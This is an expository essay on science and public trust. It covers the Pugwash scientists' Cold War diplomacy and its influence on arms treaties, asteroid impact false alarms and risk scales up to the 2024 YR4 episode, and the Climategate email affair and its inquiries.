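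Rotblat thought the meeting went well largely because about 70% of the participants were physicists, who knew one another's research and trusted one another to respect facts. A committee of five then considered three kinds of meeting: large public ones that issued resolutions, smaller ones where scientists could clarify their own thinking, and very small ones aimed at influencing governments. American and British scientists who answered a questionnaire showed little interest in public meetings, and the committee held few. In 1962, Pugwash tried a large, formal conference in London, a month after a small one in Cambridge. Everyone who attended both found the small one more useful, according to Dyson (1962), in *Pugwash 1962*.

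Rotblat was secretary-general from 1959 to 1973. He and the committee closely controlled the invitations, Kraft and Sachse (2020) write in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*. Participants read one another's papers in advance and argued about them for three to five days. They could repeat what they heard but not reveal who had said it. The organizers set aside small rooms for impromptu talks and arranged picnics and concerts so that people could speak more freely. National groups, which grew from ten in 1962 to more than thirty by 1972, reported to the committee every year and sent it an agreed sum.

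### Dropping the first sponsor

Eaton paid for the first three conferences and helped with two more. Like the Navy when it funded climate research, he had his own aims, but his were much closer to the scientists'. He wanted broad friendship with the Soviet Union, and in 1959 he urged the committee to endorse a disarmament proposal by the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Western members thought taking sides would destroy their credibility at home. In September 1960 American newspapers quoted Eaton blaming the State Department for the choice of Moscow as the site of "his" next conference. According to Sachse, a historian of the network, the three American committee members then lost patience with him. They announced publicly that he would now be only a guest.

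Breaking with Eaton was risky because other funders were wary. The Ford Foundation had recently refused to pay for a conference, partly because it found Pugwash too political. In 1961 a Senate subcommittee published a study accusing communists of exploiting the meetings. But Pugwash needed little money because its participants already had salaries from universities, academies and governments, and the national groups shared the central costs. A program that had to pay scientists or build telescopes could hardly have dropped its main donor after three years.

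The committee also declined the Soviet government's 1960 invitation to send Pugwash delegates to a world congress on disarmament. Rotblat had argued that joining such an obvious propaganda exercise would discredit the network in the West. Alexander Topchiev, the Soviet scientist who had presented the invitation, then took Rotblat aside and thanked him for opposing it.

### Meeting through the crises

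The Cuban missile crisis broke out in October 1962, the month after the London conference. The next conference took place in Dubrovnik, Yugoslavia, in September 1963. The network survived the crisis, but the timing gives no reason to think Pugwash helped end it.

Pugwash faced longer tests during the Vietnam War and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Rotblat wrote that scientists stayed in contact even when these conflicts interrupted official relations, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. Kubbig (1998), using sources that scholars had not systematically examined, also describes the scientists as "icebreakers" during the Vietnam War but notes limits to what they could do.

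Chinese scientists stopped attending Pugwash meetings after China's first nuclear test in 1964. The Czechoslovak group begged the committee not to discuss the Soviet invasion of their country at a meeting in 1969. The committee refused, and the group's participation ended. The connection between Washington and Moscow was more durable, probably because both governments found it useful. From about 1960, Western governments sent people close to them, including Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and government adviser, and Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser.

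### The 1963 test ban

In the late 1950s the American, British and Soviet governments were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Their main technical problem was that an underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismometer. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the Americans had suggested 20 visits a year, but the Soviets offered three in August 1960 and withdrew that offer in November 1961, saying the West wanted to send spies.

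At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed "black boxes" of instruments that would record tremors without foreign staff. British Pugwash (2025) credits this meeting and the discussions that followed with influencing the test ban treaty. The idea reached Khrushchev, who wrote to Kennedy in December 1962 that he would accept three automatic stations on Soviet territory, plus two or three inspections a year. The Americans wanted more inspections, and the talks stalled again.

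The treaty of August 1963 avoided the problem by leaving underground tests legal. It banned only tests in the air, in space and under water, which countries could detect from outside. The black boxes were meant for underground tests, so the treaty did not need them. They may have helped keep the two leaders talking, but that is a much smaller effect than solving the problem.

Other people also contributed to the test ban treaty. The magazine editor Norman Cousins carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev from October 1962 to August 1963. Public alarm about radioactive fallout gave both leaders a reason to stop testing in the atmosphere. Rotblat had contributed to that alarm before Pugwash existed. He analyzed the fallout that hit a Japanese fishing boat in 1954 and concluded that the new American bomb released far more radioactivity than officials admitted. His clearest influence on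 the treaty may therefore have come from informing the public, something Pugwash later tried to avoid.

Scientific training alone did not make the experts agree. In 1959, when governments sent their own scientists to discuss detection, the two sides interpreted the same kinds of data along national lines, according to Physics Today. The Americans stressed the limits of a monitoring system, which supported their government's demand for inspections.

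### The 1972 missile defense treaty

The best case for the network's influence is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country's defenses against nuclear missiles to two sites, and from 1974 to one. American scientists had concluded that such defenses would make war more likely, which many people found hard to believe because the defenses would only shoot down other weapons.

They had two reasons. The first was that defenses would speed up the arms race. Suppose a country thinks it can deter an attack only if 200 of its warheads would get through. If its rival builds a defense that stops 60% of incoming warheads, the country needs 500 warheads instead of 200, and it can usually add warheads more cheaply than the rival can add defenses.

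The second reason was that defenses would make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and a defense that can stop 150, or 15% of a full attack. If one side strikes first and destroys 800 of the other's warheads, the attacker's defense could stop 150 of the remaining 200, or 75%. Defenses would therefore give each side more reason to attack first.

At a Pugwash conference in India in January 1964, the physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet group, argued that his country should have missile defenses. American scientists kept debating him at informal meetings that year, and two who saw him both before and after those meetings thought he had become sympathetic to their view. Von Hippel (1989) writes in *Arms Control Physics* that the American scientists suggested a treaty during talks in 1964. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista made the main case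 for what happened next in his 1999 book *Unarmed Forces*. Rani tested his argument step by step in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, an analysis meant to help donors judge whether similar talks are worth funding.

| Step | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| American scientists persuade Soviet scientists | Millionshchikov's change of mind | Some Soviet citizens reached the same view by reading American articles |
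| Soviet scientists tell their leaders | They had personal and institutional links to Leonid Brezhnev, by then the Soviet leader, and his arms control commission | Very little record of what they told them |
| Leaders accept the argument | The Soviet government used it in public and in private talks | They may have repeated it to please the Americans |
| Leaders agree to limits because of it | Other known motives may not have been enough | They may already have thought the defenses would not work |

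The leaders could also have heard the argument without a scientist reporting it to them. At a 1967 conference, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits and a Soviet military official argued against them, and their dispute attracted the leaders' attention. That December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of a smaller Soviet-American study group that had grown out of Pugwash. The study group and other side meetings were probably more persuasive than the main conferences, but the scientists could hardly have arranged them without first meeting at Pugwash.

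The last step is the weakest. Brezhnev wanted an arms control agreement to improve relations with the United States. If his advisers had told him that missile defense was hopeless, he could have given it up and lost almost nothing, whatever he thought about stability. If they were still optimistic about it, he needed a reason to give it up, and the scientists' argument could have been decisive. Rani considers these two possibilities about equally likely but still counts the treaty as a major success for unofficial diplomacy.

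That seems a little generous. If there is an 80% chance that the scientists got their argument across (a guess) and a 50% chance that the leaders needed it, there is a 40% chance that the scientists made the difference. That would still be a remarkable result for a few conferences and dinners, given that the outcome was a major treaty. But Rani chose this case because it might be a big success, so it is weak evidence of what a typical meeting achieves. Rani also doubts that the treaty did much to slow the arms race.

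### Supervised delegates and missing records

Communist governments chose their delegates for political reliability, told them what to say and questioned them when they returned. At least one Soviet participant worked for the KGB. It is therefore hard to treat a Soviet delegate's statements as personal opinions. But the same supervision gave Soviet scientists a route to their leaders that many Western scientists lacked. Evangelista calls this the "paradox of state strength". Western delegates could criticize their governments freely, but officials in Washington and London distrusted them for years.

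The Western delegates were not entirely independent either. In *Article Review Forum No. 852*, a set of reviews by Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), the historian John Krige argues that it hardly mattered whether Wiesner came as a private person, because he could be relied on to express the views of official Washington. In the early 1960s the State Department also barred advisers to the new U.S. arms control agency from holding separate talks with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

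Becoming useful to governments changed Pugwash's aims. By the 1960s its American and Soviet participants mostly assumed that nuclear deterrence would continue and discussed how to make it safer. Some Japanese members, who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, thought this approach betrayed the Russell-Einstein Manifesto.

Participants also claimed to have had a large influence. In its newsletter, Pugwash (1964) said there was "little doubt" that its discussions had inspired a 1962 Soviet proposal at the United Nations. It noted that ideas raised at its conferences closely matched those in the official talks. But the influence could easily have run the other way, since governments briefed many of the people who attended.

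Historians have trouble checking such claims because the organizers preferred to discuss sensitive matters in person or by telephone. Evangelista got into several Moscow archives in the 1990s but found less than he had hoped, according to notes of a 1994 interview in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*. One of his most valuable documents was a 1972 report in which Millionshchikov tried to justify continued government support for the Soviet group, which gave him a reason to exaggerate what the meetings had achieved. Confidentiality probably helped the scientists speak frankly, but it also left them with little proof that they had changed anything.

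It is easier to show that Pugwash created contact. When it began, American and Soviet scientists had almost no other chance to discuss nuclear policy face to face. In *Confronting the German Problem*, Kraft found that East and West German scientists also began a new dialogue through Pugwash in the early 1960s.

### Pugwash since the Cold War

After the Cold War ended, Pugwash argued more openly for abolishing nuclear weapons, which Rotblat thought had been out of reach while the two blocs were rivals. In 1991 it registered with the United Nations as an international nongovernmental organization, which its leaders had long resisted for fear of losing their independence. Spector's *Top Scientists Send Nuclear Test Ban Plea To Bush, Yeltsin* reports that nine members of its executive committee wrote to Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin in June 1992 asking for a permanent ban on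 nuclear tests. In 1993 Pugwash published a study of whether a world without nuclear weapons was desirable and feasible.

Rotblat and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. The committee honored their "efforts" to reduce the role of nuclear arms and eventually eliminate them, which does not mean it found that they caused any particular treaty. Few people outside the field had heard of Pugwash before then, partly because its participants worked so quietly.

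As of 2026, Pugwash runs programs on nuclear weapons, chemical and biological weapons, regional security, and science and security. In June, Pugwash, its Finnish group and a disarmament project at SOAS University of London held a workshop in Stockholm on the effects of nuclear war. Pugwash published the workshop papers in November, nine months after New START expired (Pugwash, 2026).

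## Asteroid false alarms and how warnings are given

Pugwash scientists could keep their discussions private because they mainly wanted to reach governments. Asteroid astronomers can't, because observers around the world share their measurements of new asteroids within hours, and anyone with the right software can use them to calculate whether one might hit Earth. If the professionals say nothing, an amateur or a newspaper may announce a possible impact first.

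A false alarm is a public warning of possible harm that astronomers withdraw when they get more data. The warning may still have been justified when they gave it. If they correctly calculate a 1% chance of impact and announce it, they should expect to withdraw such warnings 99 times out of 100. A warning is a mistake if the data did not support it at the time. In both cases the public sees a frightening headline and then an all-clear, but only a mistake is a good reason to trust astronomers less.

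### Why the odds rise before they fall

Every measurement of an asteroid's position has a small error, so a few nights of observations fit many slightly different orbits. Projected years ahead, those orbits spread into a long, thin region of possible positions, mainly because the asteroid might arrive early or late. If that region crosses Earth, the chance of impact is roughly the fraction of the region that Earth covers.

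Suppose that all positions along the region are equally likely and that Earth is 13,000 km wide.

| Length of the region | Is Earth inside it? | Chance of impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1,300,000 km | Yes | 1% |
| 650,000 km | Yes | 2% |
| 430,000 km | Yes | 3% |
| 200,000 km | No | 0 |

The asteroid's path is the same in every row. New observations rule out positions at the ends of the region where the asteroid could pass. As long as Earth is still inside that region, Earth covers a larger share of what remains, so the calculated chance of impact rises. Eventually the observations rule out the part that contains Earth, and the chance drops to zero. If the asteroid were going to hit, Earth would stay inside the region and the chance would climb to 100%.

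Real uncertainty regions are densest in the middle, so the chance of impact falls more gradually. In *The Impact Hazard Assessment for Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (January 2026), Farnocchia and colleagues describe this pattern in the most recent major alarm. The chance rose while Earth was in the core of the region, then fell as Earth moved into the tail and then outside the region.

Officials sometimes reassure people that a rise in an asteroid's estimated chance of impact is normal, which is true but can mislead. An asteroid whose chance has gone from 1% to 3% is three times as likely to hit, on the evidence available. Astronomers can often predict that the estimate will probably rise a little, but only because there is also some chance that it will suddenly drop to zero. If they expected it to rise on average, they should already have announced a higher number.

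### The mistake of March 1998

On March 11, 1998, Brian Marsden, director of the Minor Planet Center, announced that 1997 XF11, an asteroid about a mile wide, would come very close to Earth in October 2028. It might pass within 30,000 miles, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Close Encounters Of the Asteroid Kind*. Marsden's office said a collision was unlikely but "not entirely out of the question".

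The office had not calculated that chance. After Marsden released his latest data, scientists at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) realized within an hour of starting work that it was essentially zero, according to *1997XF11 and Its Possible Hazard to the Earth*, a statement from that June. In *Could Asteroid 1997 XF11 Collide with Earth?*, Chodas and Yeomans (1998), who did the JPL calculations, put the predicted miss at less than a quarter of the Moon's distance from Earth. But the region of the asteroid's possible positions was very thin and passed Earth without touching it.

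Two astronomers asked Marsden that evening to issue a correction. He refused and was still telling reporters at noon the next day that the asteroid could hit, according to a critical account from the Southwest Research Institute (1998). Two JPL astronomers then found the asteroid in photographs they had taken in 1990. Those earlier positions increased the predicted miss distance to about 600,000 miles, and on March 12 JPL's *Asteroid Will Miss Earth by "Comfortable Distance" in 2028* (1998) announced a "zero probability" of impact. Marsden's office learned of this from reporters. "It sounded like we didn't have our act together," one of his colleagues said in NASW's *Asteroid Far-Miss Moves Astronomers to Rethink System*.

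Marsden (1999) defended himself in *1997 XF11*, the text of a talk to British astronomers. He said he had wanted more observations of an interesting object that others had ignored, and that astronomers found the 1990 photographs quickly because his center had posted the asteroid's predicted positions for that year. Posting the positions was useful, but the announcement was a mistake. He could have asked astronomers for help without telling the press that a collision was possible, and a proper calculation from the earlier data had already ruled out the impact without the photographs.

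Astronomers responded by agreeing to check one another's work before announcing a predicted impact. The International Astronomical Union set up a voluntary review in which a panel of specialists would examine the prediction within 72 hours.

### Two scares in 2004

A 72-hour review takes too long if the impact is a day away. On January 13, 2004, LINEAR reported a new object, AL00667, and the Minor Planet Center listed it on a public web page where observers look for discoveries to confirm. The center's software had predicted the object's positions from a few measurements, and those positions implied that it was about to hit Earth. A JPL scientist calculated about a 1 in 4 chance that the object, roughly 30 meters wide, would hit within days.

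Astronomers discussed whether to alert anyone about AL00667. That night Brian Warner, an amateur astronomer in Colorado, photographed the patch of sky where the object would be if it were on a collision course and found nothing there. It turned out to be a larger asteroid about 12 million km away. Nobody had issued a warning, and the astronomers had no procedure for a threat only hours away. JPL later built Scout, a program that automatically checks unconfirmed objects for possible impacts.

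The Apophis alert that December was a false alarm. Just before Christmas, NASA announced that the asteroid, which is more than 300 meters wide, had about a 1 in 300 chance of hitting Earth in April 2029. Within days, new observations raised the chance to 2.7%. On December 27, astronomers found Apophis in images that the Spacewatch survey had taken in March, three months before its discovery, and these ruled out the 2029 impact. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026) write in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* that the alert lasted only a few days. It also got less attention because a tsunami in the Indian Ocean killed more than 200,000 people on December 26.

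Old images ended both this alarm and the one in 1998. A position from months or years earlier narrows the range of possible orbits far more than another position from the same week. Astronomers now search their archives as soon as an asteroid looks dangerous.

### The Torino and Palermo scales

Apophis reached level 4 on the Torino scale, still the highest level for any object. Astronomers adopted the scale in 1999 to give the public a single number from 0 to 10, based on the chance of an impact and the energy it would release. Level 0 means no real hazard, and levels 8 to 10 are for collisions that are certain to happen, from local destruction to a global catastrophe. An object with at least a 1% chance of impact reaches level 3 if it could destroy a local area, and level 4 if it could devastate a region, as Apophis could.

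In 2005, a few months after the Apophis alarm, astronomers reworded the scale but kept its levels, although complaints about the wording had begun before the alarm.

| Levels | 1999 wording | 2005 wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Events meriting careful monitoring | Normal |
| 2 to 4 | Events meriting concern | Meriting attention by astronomers |
| 5 to 7 | Threatening events | Threatening |

The new text also gives the likely outcome. The entry for level 3, which Big Think reproduces, includes "Most likely, new telescopic observations will lead to re-assignment to Level 0." It recommends the attention of the public and officials only if the encounter is less than ten years away. Apophis would not have met that condition, because its possible impact was 25 years away.

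A scale with so few steps can exaggerate small differences. When astronomers discovered asteroid 2024 YR4, three monitoring centers calculated chances of impact within 20% of one another, but two rated it level 1 and the third rated it level 0.

Specialists use the Palermo scale, which compares an asteroid with the background risk from all impacts of at least the same energy:

Palermo value = log₁₀[P / (f × T)], where f = 0.03 × E^(−0.8)

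P is the chance of impact, T is the number of years until it would happen, E is the energy in megatons of TNT and f is the background rate, the number of such impacts expected per year. A value of 0 means the impact is as likely as a background impact over the same period. At −2 it is a hundredth as likely, and at +1 it is ten times as likely.

R&D World put the energy of 2024 YR4 at about eight megatons. With E = 7.8, the background rate f is 0.03 ÷ 5.17, or 0.0058 per year. The possible impact was 7.8 years away when its chance peaked at 3.1%, so f × T is 0.045. The Palermo value was log₁₀(0.031 ÷ 0.045), or about −0.2. Even at its peak, the chance of 2024 YR4 hitting was therefore about two-thirds of the background chance of an impact at least as energetic over the same period.

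This depends heavily on the background rate, which for this energy works out to one impact every 172 years. Other estimates of the rate are much lower. Farnocchia (2025), in *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, a presentation to the International Asteroid Warning Network, put the average interval between impacts by objects of this size at about 5,000 years. Boslough's figure for an explosion like Tunguska, which probably had a similar energy, is 500 years.

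| Average interval between impacts | Expected impacts in 7.8 years | Palermo value at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 172 years (the formula) | 0.045 | −0.2 |
| 500 years (Boslough) | 0.016 | +0.3 |
| 5,000 years (Farnocchia) | 0.0016 | +1.3 |

With Farnocchia's interval, the estimated chance of 2024 YR4 hitting Earth was briefly about 20 times the background chance. Astronomers can compare asteroids from different years because the formula stays fixed, but a value just below zero is weak grounds for calling an asteroid an ordinary risk.

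### How the 2024 YR4 warning worked

The ATLAS telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4 on December 27, 2024, two days after its closest approach to Earth. The best account of what followed is Borzych (2025), *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review that NASA's planetary defense office commissioned from an Air Force officer working there. He interviewed 36 specialists and read 900 emails.

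| Date | NASA's estimate | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 27, 2024 | About 0.05% | Monitoring centers identify a possible impact on December 22, 2032 |
| January 21, 2025 | 0.55% | NASA and European officials meet about the rising chance |
| January 27 | Just over 1% | Three centers raise the asteroid to Torino level 3 |
| January 29 | 1.3% | The warning network notifies the United Nations |
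| February 18 | 3.1% | The chance peaks |
| February 20 | Well below 1% | Observations from larger telescopes bring it down |
| February 24 | 0.004% | The network withdraws the warning |

The three centers are at JPL, at the European Space Agency (ESA) and in Italy. Each runs software that checks thousands of new orbits for possible impacts and updates a public risk list. The process is mostly automatic, but the teams check any result with a Palermo value above −2 before posting it. 2024 YR4 had a 0.05% chance of impact and a Palermo value of about −1.97, just high enough to require this check.

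By late January the centers disagreed on the chance of impact. JPL put it at 0.5%, the Italian center at 0.89% and ESA at 0.99%. Their analysts met to compare how much they trusted each measurement and which ones they had rejected. According to Farnocchia, they decided that small differences were acceptable but that all three estimates should pass 1% at the same time, which happened on January 27.

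This avoided a repeat of 1998, when two groups of astronomers contradicted each other in public. It could also have made the three results less independent, since analysts who want to agree may stop looking for errors once their results match. But each center kept its own method, and their estimates still differed at the peak, with JPL at 3.1%, ESA at 2.8% and the Italian center at 2.3%.

Several sets of rules applied once the chance of impact passed 1%. A 2017 NASA policy requires the agency's planetary defense office to notify other U.S. agencies, which it did by email on January 28. The warning network must issue a notice for any object wider than 10 meters with more than a 1% chance of impact. It had never used that procedure outside an exercise. The United Nations passed the notice to its members on January 30.

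The space agencies' advisory group has its own threshold for starting to plan a mission, a 1% chance of impact within 50 years by an object wider than 50 meters. 2024 YR4 appeared to meet it, but the group decided on February 5 to wait until late April or early May, when the asteroid would fade from view. Waiting was sensible because it would use only three months of the nearly eight years available, and Farnocchia had told the network the day before that the chance of impact would probably drop below 0.1%, though it rose above 20% in his worst simulation.

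For a week around the full Moon in February, nobody could observe the asteroid, so its estimated chance of impact stayed near its peak. The peak of 3.1% came from adding only two new position measurements. That same evening, data from another telescope lowered the estimate to 2.5%. Observers then used some of the world's largest telescopes, and the warning network's *Final Notification* (2025) reported that the chance had fallen to 0.004%. The network's rules require a second notice, withdrawing the warning, when the chance falls below 1%.

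Lance Benner, a radar astronomer at JPL, told Borzych that the Arecibo radar, which collapsed in 2020, would have had a reasonable chance of keeping the asteroid from reaching level 3. It could have measured the orbit by January 2 about as well as all the optical telescopes had by the following May. The Goldstone radar could also have helped until about December 29, but its three operators were away for the holidays and nobody knew yet that the asteroid mattered.

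### The chance of hitting the Moon

By late February 2025, the possible positions of asteroid 2024 YR4 in 2032 no longer included Earth, but they still included the Moon. The chance of a lunar impact then rose in the same way as the chance of an Earth impact had. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) put the lunar chance at 1.7%, and by June it was 4.3%.

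That figure is easy to check with the orbit data in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, by de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026). The uncertainty along the region was 23,000 km (one standard deviation), and the positions that would hit the Moon covered 2,630 km. If that stretch had been in the middle of the region, the chance of impact would have been 2,630 ÷ (23,000 × √(2π)), or 4.6%. It was slightly off center, so the chance was about 4.2%.

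By then the asteroid was too faint for any ground-based telescope to see until 2028. In February 2026 the James Webb Space Telescope photographed it twice, and the new position measurements cut the uncertainty by a factor of 32, to 720 km. The range of positions that would lead to a Moon impact was now about 28 standard deviations from the best estimate. De Wit and colleagues predict that 2024 YR4 will pass 22,900 km from the Moon's center, give or take 800 km (21,200 km from its surface, according to NASA). They also ruled out any impact with Earth in the next 100 years.

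No rule covered this second scare, a possible impact on the Moon. The warning network's 1% threshold applies only to impacts on Earth, and Borzych notes that neither the network nor NASA's planetary defense office has instructions to monitor lunar impacts. An impact would not have threatened people on the ground, but debris could have damaged satellites.

### More alarms from better telescopes

Farnocchia calculated that astronomers should expect an alarm with a 1% chance of impact for an asteroid the size of 2024 YR4 only about once in 50 years. Asteroids that size hit Earth about every 5,000 years, and 1 in 100 such alarms should end in an impact, so alarms should be 100 times as frequent as impacts.

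The same arithmetic gives much more frequent warnings for smaller objects. An asteroid the size of the Chelyabinsk one, about 20 meters wide, hits Earth every 50 years. If astronomers could spot every such object years ahead, one would pass a 1% chance of impact about twice a year, and the network's rules would require a notice to the United Nations each time. This has not happened because current telescopes miss nearly all of these objects.

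The Rubin Observatory and NEO Surveyor should find far more small objects. Asteroids now reach Torino level 1 two or three times a year, and the specialists Borzych consulted expected future rates between several a year and one a month. They found the rate hard to predict because better telescopes will also rule out impacts faster. *2024 YR4* (2026), a search of old images for the asteroid of that name, reports that one level 1 asteroid in 2025, about a hundred meters wide, reached an impact probability of only 1 in 8,300 before astronomers ruled out an impact.

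Raising the network's size threshold from 10 to 50 meters would avoid most of the extra notices. But the Chelyabinsk asteroid was smaller than 50 meters, and officials might blame astronomers who knew a similar one was coming and did not warn them. It might be better to keep publishing the odds for small objects on the risk lists and send formal notices only when an impact becomes much more likely or is close enough to require action.

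Alarms also take up the time of the field's few experts. Kathryn Kumamoto, who leads planetary defense work at the Livermore laboratory, said 2024 YR4 "easily overwhelmed everything else that we were doing", according to Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth’s Defenses*. In January wildfires closed JPL, and Farnocchia kept its calculations going from his home in Idaho. A few alarms a year on that scale would strain the field well before the public tired of them.

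### Credibility and support

Borzych judged the handling of 2024 YR4 "generally a public relations success" and found most news coverage accurate. In the worst error he describes, a newspaper redrew an amateur's map of where the asteroid might hit and added countries missing from the original. NASA had refused to publish such a map, partly because it would leave out the much larger area of space where the asteroid could pass safely.

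NASA also waited for internal approval before posting summaries, while ESA published more and sooner. A few outlets wrongly concluded that NASA was not involved. JPL's analysts suggested approving basic facts in advance, such as the current odds of impact and the asteroid's estimated size. That seems right, since the raw figures are already public and a delay only leaves others to explain them.

NASA's own planetary defense office commissioned this favorable review, and press coverage measures public opinion only indirectly. The Pew survey that found strong support for asteroid monitoring dates from July 2023, as the NASA Office of Inspector General notes, so it can't show what people thought after the alarm. It does suggest that the 1998 mistake did no lasting damage. A pollster could learn more by repeating the question and asking whether people would believe the next warning.

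Asteroid alarms have increased attention more than budgets. The announcement about asteroid 1997 XF11 may have helped prompt NASA's promise to Congress two months later. News about Apophis helped Rohrabacher's bill, but the bill brought in little money for years.

In May 2025, Nicola Fox, NASA's science chief, opened her testimony to a House subcommittee with the latest asteroid alarm (*Statement of Dr. Nicola J. Fox*, 2025). The Space Review reported that she told members NASA had "let the world see the science of planetary defense in action". At the same hearing, the subcommittee's senior Democrat warned that proposed budget cuts threatened that work, according to the Space Foundation's *From Detection to Deflection*. NEO Surveyor kept its funding that year, though it might have done so without the alarm. Borzych, like the auditors, thought the planetary defense office needed more staff.

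## Climategate and the defense of scientific credibility

When astronomers publicly disagreed about whether asteroid 1997 XF11 might hit Earth, old photographs settled the question within a day. Climate scientists had no such quick test in November 2009, when critics used the scientists' private emails to accuse them of dishonesty. By then, some of them had spent years refusing to give critics data.

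A scientific body is credible if people have good reason to rely on its findings, for example because it has usually been right, outsiders can check its work and it corrects its mistakes. Credibility differs from popularity because people can misjudge how reliable a body is, and from political support because a government can cut the budget of scientists whose results it has no reason to doubt.

### "Hide the decline"

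The Climatic Research Unit (CRU) at the University of East Anglia, in England, compiled one of the three main records of global temperature from weather stations, though it had only three full-time academics. NOAA and NASA compiled the other two. In mid-November 2009, about three weeks before a United Nations climate summit in Copenhagen, someone copied more than 1,000 emails and 3,000 other documents from a CRU server and put them online. Critics called the affair Climategate.

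Phil Jones, CRU's director, wrote the most quoted email in November 1999. He said he had used "Mike's Nature trick" of adding real temperatures to the lines on a graph, and had done so from 1961 for one line "to hide the decline". The decline was in temperatures that scientists had estimated from tree rings. Some critics concluded that he had hidden a fall in global temperature, but thermometers showed none, and 1998 had been the hottest year on record.

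Scientists make these estimates by measuring ring width and wood density, comparing them with thermometer readings from the same years, and applying the relationship to older wood. Suppose that between 1880 and 1960 each extra degree of summer warmth made the wood in a northern forest 2% denser. A ring from 1400 that is 1% less dense than average would then suggest a summer half a degree cooler than average. After about 1960, though, the wood in some northern forests became less dense while thermometers showed warming. Scientists call this the divergence problem, and in 2010 they had no complete explanation for it.

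Jones was making a graph for the cover of a short yearly report by the World Meteorological Organization. He cut off one tree-ring line at 1960 and continued it with thermometer readings, so it rose instead of falling. "Mike" was Michael Mann, later of Penn State University, who had published a graph in the journal *Nature*. According to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *The disclosure of climate data from the Climatic Research Unit* (2010), Jones explained that by "trick" he meant a neat technique, and even Lord Lawson, a leading critic, accepted this.

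The committee took "hide the decline" as shorthand for discarding data known to be wrong, and noted that CRU's scientists had published papers on the divergence. In *The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review*, Russell, Boulton and colleagues (2010) were more critical. They accepted that scientists may cut off or join lines on a graph like this one, but found the graph misleading because its caption did not explain that Jones had done either. Their judgment is more convincing, because people who saw the graph on the cover could not be expected to know the specialist papers.

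The divergence also raises a scientific question, because if trees stopped responding to warmth after 1960, they may have missed warm periods in the Middle Ages too. A medieval summer one degree warmer than average might look only 0.3 degrees warmer, which would make recent warming seem more unusual than it is. However, not all trees show the divergence, and the IPCC's 2007 report drew on 12 reconstructions and discussed the problem at length. The University of East Anglia's *Report of the International Panel* still found that the IPCC and others had sometimes failed to highlight it. The divergence doesn't affect the thermometer readings, which are the main evidence for recent warming.

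### Keeping papers out and deleting emails

In July 2004 Jones wrote to Mann about two papers he considered poor. Jones and a colleague, Kevin Trenberth, were leading the relevant chapter of the next IPCC report, so they could try to exclude the papers. Jones promised that they would keep them out "even if we have to redefine what the peer-review literature is". Critics inferred that a small group was suppressing dissent.

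The finished IPCC report cited both papers, although one was cited only in the final version. Jones told the House of Commons committee that he had only been commenting on the papers' quality. Russell and colleagues cleared him of misusing the IPCC process because a large group of authors shared responsibility for the text. That reasoning defends the IPCC better than it defends Jones, who had said he meant to keep the papers out.

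In a similar case the scientists had a stronger argument. In 2003 the journal Climate Research published a paper that disputed that recent warmth was unusual. Jones wrote that he would have nothing more to do with the journal until it got rid of the editor responsible. None of the paper's four reviewers had recommended rejecting it. But several other editors also thought it seriously flawed and resigned, and the publisher admitted that the journal should have asked for revisions.

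An email from May 2008 is the hardest to excuse. David Holland, a critic, had used Britain's freedom of information law to request correspondence about the 2007 IPCC report. Jones then asked Mann to delete any emails he had exchanged about the report with Keith Briffa, a colleague of Jones's at CRU who had helped write it. In January 2010 a British official said the university had mishandled Holland's requests, but that the six-month limit for prosecution had passed. The university objected that nobody had investigated the matter. The committee concluded that there was evidence of a breach, but that it was too early to say one had occurred.

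### How much outsiders could check

CRU's scientists had treated requests for data as attacks. Jones refused one from Warwick Hughes, an Australian earth scientist, because "your aim is to try and find something wrong with it", even though a good check requires someone who is trying to find mistakes.

Jones had some valid reasons to refuse. Several countries had given CRU data on condition that CRU not share it, and most of the rest was already in a public American archive. But CRU had not published the full list of 4,138 stations in its latest temperature record, so outsiders could not repeat the calculation exactly. The university logged a formal request for the list in January 2007 and released it only that October, after an appeal.

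Requests about CRU then rose from two in all of 2008 to 61 in July 2009 alone. The university called this overwhelming. Lawson replied that earlier refusals had caused the increase, which fits the order of events, though 61 requests are still a lot of work for three academics. CRU would have avoided most of this work if it had posted its data and methods with each paper.

In the most useful test of the temperature record, Russell and colleagues downloaded station readings from public archives and wrote their own program in less than two days, without any information from CRU. A program of this kind compares each station with its own average for a fixed period, so a cold mountain station and a warm valley station can both count as 0.3 degrees above normal. It then averages these differences over a grid covering the land. The results closely matched CRU's, with or without the adjustments CRU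 had made to about a tenth of the stations. The University of East Anglia later published the program, according to its report *The Independent Climate Change Email Review* (2010).

The test showed that Jones could not have invented the warming, and that critics could have found this out without his help. It could not show whether the thermometers were reliable, and Russell's team did not claim otherwise.

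### What the inquiries found

The university commissioned two inquiries, an international panel chaired by Lord Oxburgh, a geologist, and a review of the emails led by Muir Russell, a former civil servant. At Penn State, a first panel dismissed three of four allegations against Mann, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Penn State panel partially clears professor in climate e-mail inquiry*. Five professors then examined the fourth, that he had seriously departed from accepted research practice, and cleared him in July 2010 (UPI, 2010).

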